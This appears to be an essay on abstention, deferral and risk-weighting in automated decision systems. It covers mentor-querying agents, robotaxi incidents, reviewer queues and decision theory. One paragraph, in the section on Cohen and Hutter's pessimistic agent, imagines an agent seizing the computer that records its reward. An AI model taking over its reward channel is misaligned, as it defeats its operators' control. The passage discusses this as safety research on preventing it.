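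The algorithm still asks many questions. Over T rounds in n dimensions, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, this formula gives questions in 10% of rounds in one dimension and 72% in ten.

### Environments with no way back

Most agents have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to such agents in an environment where some actions can't be undone. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent with no help or prior knowledge can only guess which is which.

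The 2025 paper defines regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap, its regret therefore includes all the reward it misses afterwards. Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it acted in the states it reached, so an agent in Hell counted as a success because every action there is equally bad.

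The assumptions about the mentor are mostly the same as before. The mentor always answers, can be imperfect and follows a policy from a known and learnable set. But local similarity now means that taking the mentor's action for a similar state must lead to similar chances of reaching each next state.

Plaut and colleagues then show that the earlier kind of guarantee, on avoiding catastrophe, also limits the loss of reward. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity condition, including functions that give the chance of reaching any particular group of states. An agent that avoids catastrophe under all these functions must therefore visit nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities. Its regret in rewards is at most about T times its regret in avoiding catastrophe. The regret in avoiding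 catastrophe approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss of reward per round does too.

Both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions, the agent would still ask for help in about half of the first million rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the distance measure would have to treat them as very different.

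### Pessimistic agents

An agent can also recognize unfamiliar situations without measuring distance, by considering many theories of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then plans as follows:

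1. Take the most probable world-models until together they have more than a share κ of the total probability.
2. For each possible plan, calculate the expected reward under each of these models, and keep the lowest.
3. Choose the plan for which this lowest value is highest.

Before acting, the agent also draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if, under these two models, the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

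Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is in the agent's set of models and that the mentor's policy is in a similar set. The mentor must be available in every round but need not be optimal. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring approaches zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and imagine a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model makes the same predictions as the truth, so observations can't count against it. If κ is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. The designer doesn't need to describe E or even think of it, provided that checking for E isn't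 too complex for the agent's set of models. But the mentor can still cause E, so the result prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent is the first to cause E is at most (1 − κ)/(uv), where v is the initial probability of the true world-model and u is the probability of the pessimistic model relative to it. If v is 1% and u is 0.1%, keeping this probability below 5% requires 1 − κ to be at most one in two million. The agent would then have to take some very improbable theories seriously, and at least one of them may predict disaster from almost any action.

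Cohen acknowledges this problem in a forum post with the same title, saying it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that we could be confident is safe (michaelcohen, 2020). In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that such an agent may always defer. Cohen also says the agent is definitely intractable and that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantees.

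He suggests that much less pessimism might be enough in some cases. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that favoured the second theory might take over the computer. One that still took the first theory seriously would avoid a takeover because it would expect that to displease its operators. This requires the agent to keep only one fairly plausible theory in its set, not every possible theory of disaster.

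### Unfamiliarity within expected cost

None of these agents uses CVaR. Liaw and Plaut's agent minimizes expected regret, which amounts to maximizing expected reward. Maximizing a product of survival chances also maximizes expected reward, if a run earns 1 when it avoids catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's agent departs further from expected reward by assuming the worst among probable world-models, but it still uses expected reward within each model.

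A calculation for a single decision shows why expected reward can be enough. Suppose an agent has one chance to act at distance |x|. It gives probability q to the harmful case, in which the reward is 1 − m|x|, and otherwise expects a reward of 1. Its expected reward is

1 − qm|x|,

so it should abstain at any distance above 1/(qm). With m = 1 and q = 10%, it acts up to a distance of 10 and abstains beyond that. This is Chow's rule with an estimate that takes unfamiliarity into account, much like the earlier correction for a flawed model. CVaR for a single input would instead lower the threshold by the same factor for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

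If the agent will face similar inputs again, it has a reason to act at greater distances from familiar inputs, because it can use what it learns. An irreversible error removes that reason, since there may be no later rounds. Unfamiliarity and irreversibility can therefore justify abstaining even when the agent's best guess is that acting would be fine. But they don't justify extra caution about a familiar kind of scan with a well-measured one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake.

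## When abstaining can itself cause a catastrophe

Almost every calculation so far has treated abstaining as safe, with a fixed cost of d. That is reasonable for a cheque reader, which can leave a smudged digit to a clerk. But a driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction may be hit or block an ambulance, and when a system hands over a medical emergency, there may be nobody free to take it.

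Suppose abstaining costs d and fails with probability q, at a further cost of D. If the system hands over to a person, q includes the chance that the person answers too late or wrongly.

### Expected cost with a risk on both sides

Acting has an expected loss of pc and abstaining has an expected loss of d + qD, so the system should abstain when

pc > d + qD.

This is still Chow's rule, with the mean cost of abstaining in place of d. Only the mean matters, even if the cost is random for other reasons.

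When a failed abstention is as bad as an error, D = c and the threshold becomes q + d/c. The table uses d = 1 and q = 0.5%.

| Cost of an error or a failed abstention | Threshold if abstaining is safe | Threshold if abstaining can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5001% |

If abstaining can also lead to catastrophe, raising the stakes doesn't push the error threshold for acting towards zero, because the threshold can't fall below q, the chance that whoever takes over the case fails. Suppose an error is a million times as bad as a safe abstention. A system with a 0.4% chance of error should still act here, because whoever would take over is more likely to fail. A designer who left out q would make the system abstain, because 0.4% is 4,000 times the threshold that would apply if abstaining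 were safe.

### Comparing two tails

VaR handles this situation badly. Suppose β = 0.99, d = 1, acting fails 90% of the time, abstaining fails 2% of the time, and either failure costs 1,000. Both failure rates are above 1%, so VaR is 1,000 for acting and 1,001 for abstaining, and the system acts.

For CVaR, the system abstains when

c · min(1, p/(1 − β)) > d + D · min(1, q/(1 − β)).

If p and q are both at most 1 − β, this simplifies to pc > (1 − β)d + qD. CVaR therefore puts less weight on the certain cost d than expected cost does, but it compares the two risks in the same way. If qD is greater than pc, the system acts under either rule.

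At higher values of β, more tail aversion can reduce abstention. Suppose a dispatching system receives an unclear emergency call and can either send the town's only free ambulance or hand the call to a human dispatcher. The call has a 20% chance of being a false alarm, in which case sending the ambulance would leave other patients without one, at a cost of 100. Handing the call over costs 1 in delay and carries a 1% chance that the caller dies waiting, at a cost of 1,000.

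| Tail level β | CVaR of sending | CVaR of handing over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected cost) | 20 | 11 | hand over |
| 0.5 | 40 | 21 | hand over |
| 0.8 | 100 | 51 | hand over |
| 0.9 | 100 | 101 | send |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,001 | send |

The choice changes because sending goes wrong more often but does less harm when it does. As in the hospital example of Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, a more risk-averse system doesn't necessarily intervene less.

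The result also depends on how fully the designer describes the losses. Suppose the cost of 100 stands for a 10% chance that another patient dies, at a cost of 1,000. The expected loss from sending is still 20, so the expected-cost rule makes the same choice. But the CVaR of sending at β = 0.9 is now 200, which is higher than 101, so the system hands over.

### Lexicographic rules when no option is safe

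When abstaining can also cause a catastrophe, the lexicographic rule no longer forbids every risky action. If acting causes a catastrophe with probability r(x) and abstaining causes one with probability q, the system acts when r(x) < q and abstains when r(x) > q.

In the ambulance example, suppose only a death counts as a catastrophe. On the first description, sending carries no risk of death, so the rule favours it. On the second, sending carries a 2% risk and handing over a 1% risk, so the rule favours handing over.

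When the two risks are close, the rule needs estimates that few designers could obtain. Distinguishing a risk of one in a million from one of two in a million takes about 12 million cases of each option at the usual 95% confidence level. With fewer cases, chance differences between the estimates would determine which option the rule selects, as they can for a learning agent with no slack.

A probability cut-off may give no answer at all, since both risks can be above ε. A budget for catastrophes has a similar problem. Even a system that always picks the safer option has an expected number of catastrophes equal to the sum, over all inputs, of the lower of the two risks. No policy can meet a smaller budget. If the budget is achievable, the rule is to abstain when

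p(x)c(x) + λr(x) > d + λq,

where λ is again the implied price of a catastrophe and p(x)c(x) covers only ordinary errors.

### When both costs have infinite means

If c and D both have infinite means, expected cost and CVaR can't rank acting against abstaining. When the costs have the same distribution and p is no greater than q, acting is still clearly better, as it was for the system that errs half as often as its reviewer. If p is greater than q, neither option is better at every level, because abstaining always costs d.

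Capping losses resolves the second case, and the choice of cap matters much less than it did when abstaining was safe. If m is the mean capped cost, the system should abstain when pm > d + qm, so the threshold for p is q + d/m. The table uses the earlier Pareto cost with a = 0.7, θ = 1 and d = 1.

| Cap M | Threshold if abstaining is safe | Threshold if abstaining fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
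| 1 thousand | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 million | 0.48% | 1.48% |
| 1 billion | 0.06% | 1.06% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0075% | 1.01% |

Raising the cap from a billion to a trillion cuts the first threshold to an eighth of its value but hardly changes the second, because the two heavy tails largely cancel. The designer is then left to compare how often each option fails and how large its failures typically are.

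If the costs have the same tail index a but different minimums, θ_c for errors and θ_D for failed abstentions, the threshold approaches q(θ_D/θ_c)^a as the cap rises. When a = 0.7 and θ_D is ten times θ_c, this limit is about 5q. If the tail indices differ, the heavier tail determines the comparison once the cap is high enough, and the comparison becomes as fragile as the overtaking criterion.

### The Cruise robotaxi

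A driverless car's "safe default" of pulling over seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver had struck her and thrown her into the path of the car, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car braked late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph without ever recognizing that a person was there, and stopped only because it detected a problem with its own motion.

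Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It incorrectly classified this one as a side impact and so tried to pull over. Cruise later published findings by the engineering firm Exponent, which identified a mapping error as a contributing factor. The software failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane, where moving would have achieved little.

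California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The order also alleges that Cruise failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting the day after the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped.

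The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Pulling over and staying put are both ways of abstaining from the journey, and each has its own risks.

An expected-cost rule alone would have favoured staying put. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. The car had just made an emergency stop for an object it treated as a possible person, so a sensible estimate could hardly have been that low. The failure was in the classification, which included no uncertainty for a decision rule to use.

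Waiting even briefly would have helped. According to Koopman, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a later paper from 2024, suggests that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging.

### The San Francisco power outage

Two years later, waiting for remote confirmation caused trouble in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes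 a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog that added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some signals were out by noon without notable problems for its cars. But requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo says that not all of the stops involved dark signals.

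An account of a later public hearing by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops, not cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. But the account's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. The account also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

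Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Requesting confirmation became dangerous when hundreds of cars did it at once.

### Why abstentions pile up

When systems share reviewers, abstaining is riskier the more of them abstain at once. Two cars are normally unlikely to need help in the same minute, but in a blackout every car meets the same unusual condition, so their requests are correlated. The agents in the last section that ask a mentor avoid this problem only because their mentor always answers.

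A simple calculation shows how quickly a queue can form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. For illustration, suppose that 20 reviewers serve 800 cars, a similar ratio, and take one minute per request.

On a normal day, each car asks for help about once an hour. The reviewers receive 13 requests a minute and can handle 20. If requests arrive independently and review times vary randomly around one minute, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under a second for a reviewer.

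Now suppose that a blackout makes every car ask after five minutes of driving. To avoid delays, the reviewers would need to answer 800/6, or about 133, requests a minute. They can still answer only 20, so each car gets an answer once every 800/20 = 40 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 35, so about 700 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment. About 600 are already stopped after the first ten minutes.

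Partial remedies help little. Either doubling the reviewers to 40 or halving how often cars request review still leaves 600 cars stationary. The queue disappears only with about 133 reviewers or if each car drives for at least 39 minutes between requests.

This makes it expensive to rely on backup staff alone. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations in catastrophic failures. Waymo has instead concentrated on reducing requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert.

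The queue also makes the decision rule fail for a single car. Suppose each minute of standing still adds a loss of 1, and crossing a dark junction without confirmation has an expected loss of 5. On a normal day, asking adds a loss of about 1, so the car should ask. During the blackout, asking adds a loss of 35, so the car should cross. If the designer estimated d from ordinary days, the car would ask in both cases.

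Even if a car's decision rule includes the current wait, the car will request review too often because the rule omits the delay to other cars. Each request occupies a reviewer for a minute, which delays each of the other 799 cars by a twentieth of a minute, or about 40 minutes in total. Including the car's own wait, the request causes a loss of about 75. If every car compared only its own wait with the loss of 5 from crossing, requests would fall until the wait was five minutes and about 200 cars were still using the service. Requesting review would then be no better than crossing, so the reviewers would provide no net benefit. Restricting requests to about 100 cars at the most dangerous junctions would keep the wait close to a minute.

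The order of the answers matters too. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage. Freeing one car may require freeing another first, which is difficult when the company treats each car as independent.

CVaR of the total loss accounts for such bad days, but here it counts against abstaining. At β = 0.99, delays that occur only on the worst 1% of days count 100 times as much as they do in the expected loss. Errors can also be correlated, so a designer has to compare the bad days caused by delays with those caused by errors.

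In a flood, it can be dangerous for a robotaxi either to keep driving or to stop. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Later in the year, its cars stopped in flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic.

### Reviewers miss rare dangers

Even when there are enough reviewers, they may miss errors, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

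Experts have the same problem. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. Ignoring a reminder isn't always a mistake, so this finding is weaker evidence about accuracy than the mammogram study.

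These effects can make extra abstention harmful even when reviewers have plenty of time. Suppose a system handles 120 dangerous cases among many thousands of harmless ones, and always errs on a dangerous case unless a reviewer catches it. With a high threshold for abstaining, it refers 200 cases to reviewers, 100 of them dangerous. If reviewers miss 12% of the dangerous cases, 32 errors get through, 12 that reviewers missed and 20 that the system kept. With a lower threshold, it refers 10,000 cases, 110 of them dangerous. If reviewers now miss 30% of the dangerous cases, 43 errors get through, 33 missed and 10 kept, even though the system referred more of the dangerous cases.

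## Whether rare catastrophes deserve more weight than probability times cost

CVaR, the square-root measure and lexicographic rules can all make a system give a rare catastrophe more weight than its probability times its cost. We can calculate the extra weight, but whether it is justified depends on what c measures and which attitudes to risk are reasonable.

### Counting severity twice

Chow described losses as negative utility. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, utilities come from a person's choices between gambles, so they already reflect that person's fear of disaster. Suppose the owner of a company's records is indifferent between paying a reviewer 1 and accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing them. Losing the records then costs 10,000 on her scale. If a designer applies CVaR at β = 0.99 to that figure, the system abstains whenever the chance of losing the records is above one in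 a million. That threshold is a hundredth of hers, because CVaR adds weight to a cost that already includes her caution.

Whether extra weight is double counting depends on where c comes from. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, distinguish two ways to understand expected value. On the first, how much worse one outcome is than another doesn't depend on what anyone would choose under risk. On the second, "how much worse" is defined by the theory of choice under risk. Extra weight is double counting on the second view, but not necessarily on the first. The owner might think that losing the records is 3,000 times as bad as paying the fee and still pay it to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing them. Costs taken from invoices don't include an attitude to risk either.

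For a single input with one possible loss, an observer can't tell from a system's behavior whether it uses a higher c or a more cautious rule. A threshold of one in a million could come from expected cost with c = 1,000,000 or from CVaR with c = 10,000. The two rules behave differently when the same risk is part of a larger gamble.

### A pair of choices that breaks independence

Expected utility requires independence. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y, as long as the same thing happens in the other 90% of cases.

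Consider a designer who faces two choices:

- **The case has arrived.** Abstaining loses 1 for certain. Acting has a 0.08% chance of losing 1,000. The designer abstains.
- **The case may arrive.** There is a 10% chance that it will reach the system, and otherwise nothing is lost. A plan to abstain has a 10% chance of losing 1, and a plan to act has a 0.008% chance of losing 1,000. The designer plans to act.

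Each choice seems reasonable, but together they break independence, because the second is a 10% chance of facing the first. They also allow the designer to lose money for nothing. If the system's standing instruction is to abstain, the designer pays 0.02 in the morning to change it to "act", then 0.5 to change it back when the case arrives. The designer has paid 0.52, and the system abstains as it would have anyway. A designer could avoid this by sticking to the morning's plan, but would then have to act in a case where abstaining seems better.

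Many people make choices like these. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, discusses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, based on a puzzle by Maurice Allais. At least 65% of the subjects preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and also preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u is their utility for money and u(0) = 0, the first preference implies

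0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500),

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both.

This shows how people choose, but not how they should choose. Arif Ahmed makes the same point about the Allais choices in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. Someone who accepts independence can raise c as high as they like, but must use the same c in both of the designer's choices.

### The long run

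Minimising expected cost also has a practical justification, because over many independent decisions the average loss approaches the expected loss. If the case above arises a million times, abstaining every time loses a million, while acting leads to about 800 errors and a total loss of about 800,000. Always abstaining is almost certain to lose more, since the chance that the errors add up to more than a million is below one in a billion.

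When catastrophes are rare, however, a system may make too few decisions for its average loss to approach the expected loss. Over n decisions with error probability p, the number of errors typically varies by about 1/√(np) of its average. Reducing that variation to 10% takes about 100/p decisions, which is 125,000 in this example but 100 million if p is one in a million. A system that makes only 1,000 decisions at one-in-a-million risk has a 99.9% chance of making no errors, so its average loss will be either zero or far above the expected loss.

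The long-run argument therefore supports expected cost for large fleets with fairly frequent, independent errors and a finite mean cost. For a single decision with very high stakes, the case for expected cost has to rest on the axioms. But averages failing to settle isn't a reason to give catastrophes extra weight.

### Buchak's risk function

Lara Buchak rejects the independence axiom. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she argues that rational decisions depend on attitudes to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. Two people may agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but one may care more about what happens if things go badly.

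Following *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to u_k. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least u_j)) · (u_j − u_(j−1)), for j from 2 to k.

A person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) is less than q, uncertain improvements count for less, so bad outcomes count for more.

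For an abstaining system, the worst outcome of acting is −c, and there is a 1 − p chance of improving on it by c. The system therefore abstains when

c · [1 − r(1 − p)] > d.

With r(q) = q², an error probability of 0.08% and an error cost of 1,000, the weighted cost of acting is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9992²) ≈ 1.6. Abstaining costs 1, so the system abstains, although the expected cost of acting is only 0.8. If the case has only a 10% chance of arriving, the weighted cost is 0.16 for acting and 0.19 for abstaining, so the system plans to act, which gives the same pair of choices that violated independence earlier.

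Buchak's theory has an answer to the double-counting objection, because utility measures only how good the outcomes are and r captures the attitude to risk. A designer who uses the theory therefore can't take c directly from choices between gambles, as the owner of the records did, because those choices also reflect r.

But the theory doesn't necessarily single out catastrophes. For small p, the weight on an error is about p times the slope of r at 1. With r(q) = q², the slope is 2, so the threshold for abstaining falls from 10% to 5.1% when an error costs 10, and from 0.1% to 0.05% when it costs 1,000. This roughly doubles the weight on any rare error, whether catastrophic or minor. A steeper function such as q^100 multiplies the weight on very rare errors by about 100, but it also treats a 1% chance of any loss as 63%. The extra weight grows without limit as p falls only if the slope at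 1 is infinite, as it is for the square-root measure, where r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q).

One argument for a separate risk function comes from small bets. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites Matthew Rabin's 2000 theorem. If an expected-utility maximizer turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Since many people would refuse the first bet and accept some version of the second, diminishing utility can't fully explain their caution. This is good evidence that people's attitudes to small bets involve something besides utility, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, where a large cost c can explain a great deal of caution.

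Buchak therefore offers a different rule that a thoughtful person could accept. Whether it gives rare catastrophes extra weight depends on the slope of r at 1, which the theory leaves to the individual.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

Chichilnisky argues that expected utility gives rare events too little weight. She proves that expected utility with bounded utilities is what she calls insensitive to small-probability events: for any two options, there is some probability ε such that changing what happens in events less likely than ε never reverses their ranking.

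The result is less damaging to expected utility than it sounds, because ε depends on the two options and on the largest possible loss. Suppose acting has an expected utility 0.5 higher than abstaining, and no loss can exceed a million. The formula in Chichilnisky's proof then gives an ε of 1 in 12 million. Events less likely than that can't reverse the ranking because they can't add 0.5 to the expected loss. If the cap were a billion, ε would be a thousand times smaller. Expected utility still counts every catastrophe at its full probability times cost.

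Chichilnisky's alternative has three axioms:

1. The value of an option depends linearly and continuously on the utilities of its outcomes.
2. The ranking is not insensitive to small-probability events.
3. The ranking is not insensitive to large-probability events.

She shows that every criterion satisfying them has the form

W = w · E[u] + (1 − w) · φ(u), with w between 0 and 1.

The first term is expected utility. The second, φ, is a "purely finitely additive measure", which gives zero weight to every bounded set of states but has a total weight of 1. In Chichilnisky's simplest example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with falling probabilities, and φ is the limit of utility as the state number increases.

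For example, let state s have probability 2^(−s) and let w = 0.99. Suppose an error causes a loss of a million and happens only in state 20, whose probability is about one in a million. The limit φ is zero, because no error happens in later states. Acting counts as a loss of about 0.94, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.95. Now suppose the error happens in every state from 200 onwards, which have a total probability of about 10^(−60). The limit is now a loss of a million, so the second term is 10,000, and the system should abstain if abstaining loses less than that.

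So the criterion gives no extra weight to an ordinary one-in-a-million catastrophe but treats a far less likely one as if it had a 1% chance. Whether a catastrophe gets the extra weight depends on whether it extends through infinitely many states, which has nothing to do with how harmful it is. Designers of real systems could hardly tell which catastrophes meet that condition.

Chichilnisky's practical example is more sensible. An electricity company chooses a plan that maximizes expected output while also minimizing the probability of a blackout. If the company combines these goals by subtracting a penalty K times the probability of a blackout, it is maximizing

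E[output − K · (1 if there is a blackout, 0 if not)].

This is ordinary expected utility with a high cost for blackouts.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* (2015), the economist Peter Hammond points out that Chichilnisky's approach no longer requires probabilities to be countably additive, a property that standard probability theory relies on. Without it, the chance that at least one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs may not equal the sum of their chances. Hammond suggests looking for a theory that keeps countable additivity and represents extremely rare events with infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

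He also discusses catastrophes for which no payment can compensate once their probability is high enough. Ordinary expected utility can produce this result. If money can improve someone's life by at most B and a catastrophe makes it worse by K, no payment compensates for a risk p above B/(B + K). When K is 99 times B, this limit is 1%.

In a later paper, Chichilnisky objects that the usual continuity axioms would have people accept a small enough risk of death for a few cents, but people do this whenever they cross a busy road to a slightly cheaper shop. Other economists worry that expected utility gives catastrophes too much weight. In *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, Buchholz and Schymura (2012) find that with plausible risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the calculation even when its probability is negligible. With low risk aversion, its influence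 disappears as its probability approaches zero. In the 2010 version of the paper, they add that most alternatives to expected utility give catastrophes more attention, which might make their dominance worse.

The blackout example supports a higher c, but the axioms don't give designers a rule they could use.

### Losses that end the game

Another argument for extra caution is that averages mislead anyone who can't continue after a loss. The average over a thousand gamblers includes the winnings of those who stay solvent, which a bankrupt gambler can't collect.

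The physicist Ole Peters illustrates a related point with a repeated bet that increases your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a win and a loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, half the players have lost at least 99% of their money, and a few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

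This doesn't require a new rule if c measures what a loss does to the future. Suppose an error costs c₀ immediately and also leads the operator to shut the system down for good. Let V be the value of the work that the system would otherwise have done. The full cost of the error is c₀ + V, so the system should abstain when

p > d/(c₀ + V).

Suppose c₀ = 100, d = 1 and the system has 10,000 routine inputs left, each with a 0.01% chance of an error that would end its work. If it acts on every input, it will reach about 6,320 of them on average, because an error may stop it early. The average gain on each is 0.99, so V is about 6,260. Now suppose an unusual input arrives first, with a 0.5% chance of such an error. If only the immediate cost counts, the threshold is 1% and the system should act. Adding V to the cost lowers the threshold to 0.016%, so the system should abstain. If the unusual input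 were the last one, V would be zero and the system should act.

The same reasoning applies to the repeated bet. A player who values every doubling of wealth equally should measure outcomes by the logarithm of wealth. Each round changes that logarithm by ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6 on average, which is negative, so the player should refuse. A player who cares only about average wealth should accept, even though they will almost certainly lose most of their wealth over many rounds.

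Ruin is therefore a strong reason to set c higher, especially when designers have estimated c from the immediate damage. It is a reason to use a different rule only if someone still objects to minimizing expected cost after c includes everything the loss would take away. Bradley Monton raises such an objection in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door" because they give up too much for tiny chances of enormous gains.

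### When tiny probabilities decide everything

An abstaining system could also waste all its resources avoiding more and more improbable disasters. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem isn't limited to expected utility. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years, and almost certainly dies that night.

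They also describe a version with losses, which applies directly to abstaining. A 99.9% chance of a ten-day outage seems worse than a certain one-day outage, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred-day outage seems worse still. If each further step like this makes things worse, a system should accept the certain one-day outage to avoid a 1 in 10^21 chance of an outage lasting 10^50,000 days. The argument also works for a certain loss of any size.

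This leaves three unattractive options. Under a **reckless** theory, the conclusion holds, so a large enough possible loss, however unlikely, outweighs a certain one. Under a **timid** theory, one of the steps fails, because at some point a slightly lower probability matters more than any increase in the size of the loss. Under a **non-transitive** theory, every step holds, but the last option is not worse than the first.

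Chow's rule is reckless if costs have no upper limit and timid if they do. Buchak's theory has the same problem. Its risk function r is strictly increasing, so any possible error gets some positive weight, and a large enough error cost c always outweighs the cost of abstaining, d.

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible because it leads to extreme risk-seeking. If losses count only up to a cap M, a system should prefer a 50% chance of losing 100M to a certain loss of M. Timidity can also make decisions depend on events that nobody involved can influence. If the cap applies to total harm in the world, and a distant war has already caused nearly that much, a system's errors would count for almost nothing.

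They also use a raffle to argue against timidity. A mechanism has a 10% chance of being activated, and if activated it saves 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 lives when activated, except in 1% of those cases, when it saves 999. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. Each version seems clearly better than the last, because when activated it almost always saves ten times as many lives and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Some timid theories rank this below the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, so they have to reject at least one of the improvements.

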